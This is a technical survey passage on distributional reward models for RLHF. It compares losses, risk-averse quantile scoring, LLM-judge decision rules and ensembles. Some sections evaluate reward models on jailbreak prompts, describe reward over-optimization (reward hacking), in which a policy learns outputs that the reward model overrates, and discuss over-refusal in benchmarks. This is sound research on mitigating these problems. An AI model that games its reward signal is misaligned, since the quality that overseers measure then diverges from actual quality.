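The preference data are poorly suited to testing whether modelling disagreement helps, because the researchers removed most of the disagreement. They dropped pairs on which annotators differed widely and pairs whose average preference was close to zero. This filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

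*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with many language models, and regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin. The Bradley-Terry models appear to have used only the direction of each preference, so this result too may reflect the extra information in ratings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on two datasets. Both methods are forms of classification, so the result isn't evidence about whether cross-entropy or squared error works better.

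*Diverging Preferences* tests this more directly by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on individual annotators' ratings from 1 to 5. One version learned to predict a single number using squared error, and the other learned to predict a probability for each rating using a classification loss. The squared-error model agreed with annotators' preferences 67.5% of the time and the classifier 65.9%. A difference of 1.6 points means little with 500 test pairs, but the results show no sign of the improvement that classification brought on Atari.

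*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its model, OPRM, rates each response from 1 to 9 and takes the distribution from the probabilities that the language model already gives to those nine digits. It learns from comparisons by maximizing the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating:

$$P(S_c > S_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j)$$

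Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses. Replacing this loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. The output layer may explain part of the gain, because Bradley-Terry models usually add a new scoring layer, while OPRM reuses what the language model has learned about numbers.

OPRM's loss also distorts the distributions. Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a 5 or a 6, and the rejected one a 4 or a 5. The chosen response then wins with probability 0.75. Training can raise that probability to 1 by moving the chosen response's score to 9 and the rejected one's to 1, even if both responses are mediocre. To counteract this, the researchers added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the model to keep its probability in the matching third of the scale.

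In a test on role-playing conversations, OPRM averaged 64.3% across four measures, compared with 63.5% for Bradley-Terry and 64.2% for Bradley-Terry with a margin. Adding the quality labels raised OPRM to 65.4%, so richer labels again helped more than the distribution did.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that margins and scaling are improvised, because they aren't based on a model of how people choose between "better" and "much better". It proposes ordinal regression, in which a person gives the stronger label when the hidden score difference passes a threshold. Training fits the thresholds along with the scores, so the designer doesn't have to choose them.

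### Text generation and attributes as auxiliary tasks

Reward models inherit their features from a language model, so an auxiliary task may be more useful for preserving good features than for creating them. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from the concern that a new, randomly initialized scoring layer can distort the inherited features early in training. They kept the layer that predicts the next word and trained it alongside the scoring layer:

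$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ trains the network to make the chosen responses more probable. Both layers use the same features, so the features have to remain useful for writing text. The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested it on new comparisons from the same collection and on two datasets with different kinds of prompts and responses.

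| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

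The auxiliary task helped much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. With 400,000 pairs, it added 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback, the familiar dataset, and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar one. When the researchers froze the features inherited from the language model and trained only a new scoring network, accuracy on Unified-Feedback was just 63.8%. The features therefore need to change, but not so much that they lose what the language model had learned.

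The comparison holds the base model and the preference data fixed, so the text-generation loss probably caused the gain. It may prevent overfitting in general rather than protect particular features, but simpler remedies for overfitting helped less. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less confident predictions, lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment with both amounts of data.

The evidence for predicting several attributes is weaker. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.4% when the reward model was trained on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. The five-attribute model was more accurate on difficult chat (85.5% against 84.2%) but less accurate in the other three categories.

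*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to combine attribute ratings with comparisons. A model with small errors on individual responses will rarely misorder two clearly different responses. In a simple version of the argument, if the true scores differ by $\delta$, the order reverses only if the errors differ by at least $\delta$, which has probability at most $4\,\text{MSE}/\delta^2$. With a mean squared error of 0.04 and a gap of 1, the bound is 16%. The argument shows that accurate ratings help with comparisons, but not that extra attributes improve the features.

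### Risk-averse scoring of unsafe responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional preference learning on an equal mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, without labels showing which were which. They compared standard reward models with two versions of the method, one that predicts a normal distribution of scores and one that predicts probabilities over fixed score levels.

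The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. The test also measured how often each model agreed with people about helpfulness on harmless prompts. The risk-averse versions score a response by its 1% quantile instead of its mean.

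| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

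When they scored responses by the mean of the predicted reward distribution, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. Scoring by the 1% quantile instead, without retraining, cut the jailbreak rate by a third for one model and by more than half for the other. In Atari, by contrast, most of the gain appeared while agents still acted on the mean.

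A case with invented numbers shows how the switch can change the winner. A prompt asks for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response is helpful but divides the labels, and has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations:

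| Response | Mean | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1.0 | 1.0 − 2.33 × 1.5 = −2.5 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.5 = −0.7 |

The harmful answer has a higher mean reward than the refusal. Their rewards are equal at half a standard deviation below the mean, so the refusal scores higher at any quantile below about 31%.

The distributional models also detected the mixture of labels. In the version that predicts a normal distribution, differences between responses accounted for 0.89 of the variance when the model trained only on helpfulness data, 0.77 when it trained only on harmlessness data, and 0.53 when it trained on both.

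These results concern which of two existing responses a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the risk-averse score, so they didn't test whether such a chatbot would give fewer harmful answers or just refuse more requests.

### Dorka's quantile reward model

Dorka trained a language model on a risk-averse score. The reward model uses the frozen features of an existing Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters. Linear quantile regression on these features predicts 19 quantiles of the ratings, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. Dorka took the ratings from eight datasets and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

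A *gating network* then decides how much each attribute matters for a prompt. It reads only the prompt and outputs weights $g_m$ that add up to 1, and the model combines the quantiles of the attributes with these weights:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

Dorka trained the gating network on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of the combined distribution.

Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture of the attributes' distributions, although Dorka describes the result that way. Suppose a response always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and both weights are ½. A mixture would put half the probability on 0 and half on 1, whereas averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 with certainty. The final spread therefore reflects only the spread within each attribute, not the conflict between attributes. In the jailbreak experiment, the lower quantile was useful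 because helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted.

The quantile model scored 91.2% on RewardBench. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8%. The quantile model did better on difficult chat (78.5% against 76.8%) and worse on safety (91.1% against 92.2%). Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting annotations better, but a gap of 0.4 points could also come from other details of training, such as the limit of 60,000 examples per attribute. The gap can't come from quantile learning improving the features, because the features were frozen.

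The Bradley-Terry model that supplied the features scored 83.6%. The much larger gain over that model can't be due to the distribution alone, because ArmoRM achieved most of it while predicting single numbers.

For the risk-aware experiment, Dorka trained two copies of a language model. One received the mean of the reward distribution as its reward, and the other received the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which penalizes low scores heavily. The risk-aware copy ended with higher 5% to 25% quantiles and about the same mean. Dorka concludes that it produced fewer very poor responses. However, Dorka used the same reward model for training and testing, so the experiment shows that training can raise these quantiles, but not that readers would find fewer responses very poor.

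*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) represents the reward distribution with samples. Like floq's network, its network starts from random noise and refines it in steps, but it produces a possible reward instead of a value estimate. The standard way to score a response is to average many samples, and the researchers also study rules that reject responses with uncertain rewards or penalize risk.

### Learning which responses divide people

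*Diverging Preferences* used two datasets that kept each annotator's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, and 39% of pairs produced real disagreement, not counting cases where everyone chose a tie or a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, with three to five people per pair, the figure was 24%. In samples of these pairs that the researchers examined by hand, people often disagreed about length, format or how to interpret a vague request. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

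One of the study's models predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The difference between two responses' scores is then normally distributed, with variance

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

The correlation $\rho$ is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie, since people tend to give similar responses similar scores. A score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference.

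These categories provide information about the spread that simple wins don't. Suppose A's mean is higher by 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0. With standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that 24% of people significantly prefer A and 8% significantly prefer B. With standard deviations of 0.25, it predicts hardly any significant preferences. Because the thresholds are fixed, doubling all the means and standard deviations would change the model's predictions, whereas it wouldn't change those of a model trained only on wins.

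The researchers tested whether each model could identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with disagreement ranks above a randomly chosen pair without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
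| Squared error, all annotations | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, trained on wins only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all categories | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-level classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing at this task, even though they had trained on every annotator's judgment. The classifier did best on HelpSteer2. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings, so the score is high only when both are likely. A response with a 30% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 5 scores 0.09, while one with a 1% chance of a 1 and an 80% chance of a 5 scores 0.008.

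An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest, so a developer who relied on the classifier would often flag the wrong pairs. The model trained only on wins also ranked responses badly here. It uses the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which matched the standard model on helpfulness in their own experiment. The difference may come from the small size of MultiPref, which has only about 10,000 pairs.

### Language models as judges

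Developers often grade responses with a language model instead of a reward model. Such a judge also produces a distribution, because it assigns a probability to every possible grade before it outputs one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared ways of turning this distribution into a decision without training the judge further.

The usual method takes the most likely grade, the mode. The alternatives include the mean, the 1% quantile and a *risk-averse mean*, which subtracts a measure of the downside:

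$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathbb{E}[X] - X,\, 0)^2\big]}$$

If a judge gives one response a 4 or an 8 with equal probability and always gives another a 5, their mean scores are 6 and 5. The first response has a downside of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2^2} \approx 1.4$, which lowers its risk-averse mean to 4.6, so the second response ranks higher.

The table shows accuracy with grades from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning before the grade. The MT-Bench results include only pairs on which the human judges agreed.

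| Rule | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| 1% quantile | 84.3% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using the mean, which beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across all judges and settings. The main reason is that the mode produces many ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of the RewardBench tasks, and the mean favoured the right response in 72% of those ties. OPRM had a similar problem and performed 8.7% to 17.5% worse when it used the most likely rating instead of the mean.

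Risk aversion added at most 0.6 points to the mean. The 1% quantile looks more useful compared with the mode, but it also produces fewer ties. With grades from 1 to 99, which make ties rarer, its accuracy for GPT-4o on RewardBench rose to 86.4%, close to the mean's 86.7%.

Asking the judge to write an explanation before grading often reduced its accuracy. The explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning and narrows its score distribution. When Llama-3.1-8B graded RewardBench responses using the mean of that distribution, its accuracy was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one.

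A judge's spread may have little to do with disagreement among people. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language-model judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and in 73% of those where they agreed on a preference. The judge gave its verdicts in words, so the experiment doesn't show whether its underlying probabilities would have revealed more about the disagreement.

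### Which comparisons isolate the distribution

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues: mean or 1% quantile | Trained reward model | Decision rule |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi: mean or risk-averse mean | Judge's probabilities | Decision rule |
| *Diverging Preferences*: squared error or classifier | Base model and ratings | Output layer and loss |
| OPRM or Bradley-Terry | Base model | Loss, and possibly the output layer |
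| Dorka's model or ArmoRM | Base model and sources of ratings | Loss and other training details |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues: ratings or preferences | Base model, prompts and responses | Labels and loss |

Only the comparisons in the first two rows isolate the effect of using the distribution, and they test risk aversion. None of the others fully separates the effect of learning a distribution from that of changing the loss. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the comparison between C51 and HL-Gauss with human ratings. If four people rate a response 1, 1, 5 and 5, C51 would learn two peaks, at 1 and 5, while HL-Gauss would learn a single hump around the average of 3. Both would have the same kind of output and the same loss, so a difference in accuracy would come from learning the real distribution of ratings.

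### Reward over-optimization

A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Its score then keeps rising while the actual quality of its responses falls, which researchers call *over-optimization* or reward hacking. These errors are mostly epistemic, because the reward model is wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, and they are distinct from the spread of human opinion.

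Ensembles target epistemic uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and compares three ways of combining their scores. The mean isn't cautious, because one model that badly overrates a response can raise it. The lowest score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from their mean.

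An invented example with three responses shows how this differs from a penalty on predicted spread:

| Response | Scores from three models | Predicted spread of opinion | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Odd text that fools one model | 1, 3, 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Joke that divides readers | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

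The lowest-score rule rejects the odd text but picks the joke, because the models agree about the joke's average. The spread penalty does the opposite. A distributional model might also predict a wide spread for strange responses, but its training doesn't require this. An ensemble of distributional models could measure both kinds of uncertainty, as Jiang and colleagues' exploring agents did in games.

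Members of an ensemble may share the same mistake, especially if they start from the same language model. Ensembles also take more memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models in a simulation. They trained new reward models with 2 or 7 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. In one test, a language model wrote up to 405 responses per prompt, and a new reward model picked the one it scored highest. With the 7-billion-parameter versions, the gold score of the chosen responses reached about 0.5 for the ordinary model and 1.5 for the one trained with the text-generation loss.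 Ensembles helped, particularly with the lowest-score rule, but less than the text-generation loss.

Training the language model with PPO produced stronger over-optimization. For the baseline methods, gold scores began to fall early in training while the scores being optimized kept rising. With the text-generation loss, both scores rose. Making the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar responses may therefore work better than penalizing its uncertainty, at least with such small ensembles.

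*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses a problem with three actions to show why the variance of a reward estimate matters. The starting policy picks each action equally often and has an average reward of 1.48. If a developer improves the policy using noisy reward estimates and ignores how noisy each one is, the new policy has a 39% chance of doing worse than the old one. Giving less weight to the noisier estimate reduces this chance to 0.15%. The variance here measures error in the estimated reward, so it is epistemic.

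*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also uses a predicted distribution for the same purpose. It gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the mean during training. It calculates the uncertainty by comparing the response's distribution with those of other recent responses, rather than using the standard deviation directly.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a distributional reward model should replace the various ensemble rules. One of its two justifications is robustness: the developer assumes that the true reward distribution may be somewhat worse than the predicted one. The standard solution to this kind of problem replaces the reward by

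$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

This ranks responses in the same order as Dorka's risk-aware score, so the same formula can reflect either distrust of the reward model or concern for dissatisfied readers, depending on what the distribution represents. If the distribution describes only disagreement among readers, the formula offers little protection against text that the reward model scores too highly.

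### Does caution favour bland answers?

Choosing responses by a low quantile of their ratings is cautious, but it may rule out every answer that some people dislike. Suppose 90% of readers rate a joke 5 and the rest rate it 1, while everyone rates a dull alternative 3. The joke's mean is 4.6, but its 5% quantile is 1, so a developer who uses that quantile picks the dull alternative. A 1% quantile is even stricter, because low ratings from slightly more than 1% of readers are enough to rule out a response.

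Caution can protect a minority or overrule it. In the college-admissions example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant. The result depends on how the low-income users rate an answer without it:

| Answer | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Mean | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 6.5 | 10 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
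| Omits it, and low-income users notice the harm | 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Omits it, and low-income users don't know what they are missing | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

If low-income users notice the harm, both rules favour mentioning the grant, the cautious rule more strongly. If they don't notice it, the mean still favours mentioning the grant, but the cautious rule favours omitting it because mentioning it would slightly annoy the majority. Benefits to a few people don't raise a low quantile, however large they are.

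Mild caution may do little harm. In the jailbreak experiment, using the 1% quantile did not change the fixed-level model's helpfulness accuracy, and Dorka's risk-aware model kept about the same mean reward. But neither measure would detect bland responses. A reward model can rank pairs correctly and still train a chatbot to give every user the same safe answer, so an experiment would also need to measure how varied and original the responses are.

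Developers can also reserve a low quantile of the predicted reward for high-stakes prompts. It makes sense for a question about dangerous drug combinations, where one terrible answer matters more than many good ones, while the mean makes more sense for a request for a joke. This requires a way to recognize high-stakes prompts, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the least satisfied readers.

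A third option is to use the spread to find disagreement without automatically penalizing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers first examine the responses with a wide spread to find out why people differ. *Diverging Preferences* applied this idea to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. The researchers ranked the prompts with their five-level classifier and read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, the answers differed in whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, a chatbot responded to a vague request by asking for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer in five of those cases. The researchers suggest removing such prompts from general benchmarks so that developers don't lose points for a policy of refusing or asking for clarification that many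 users would support.
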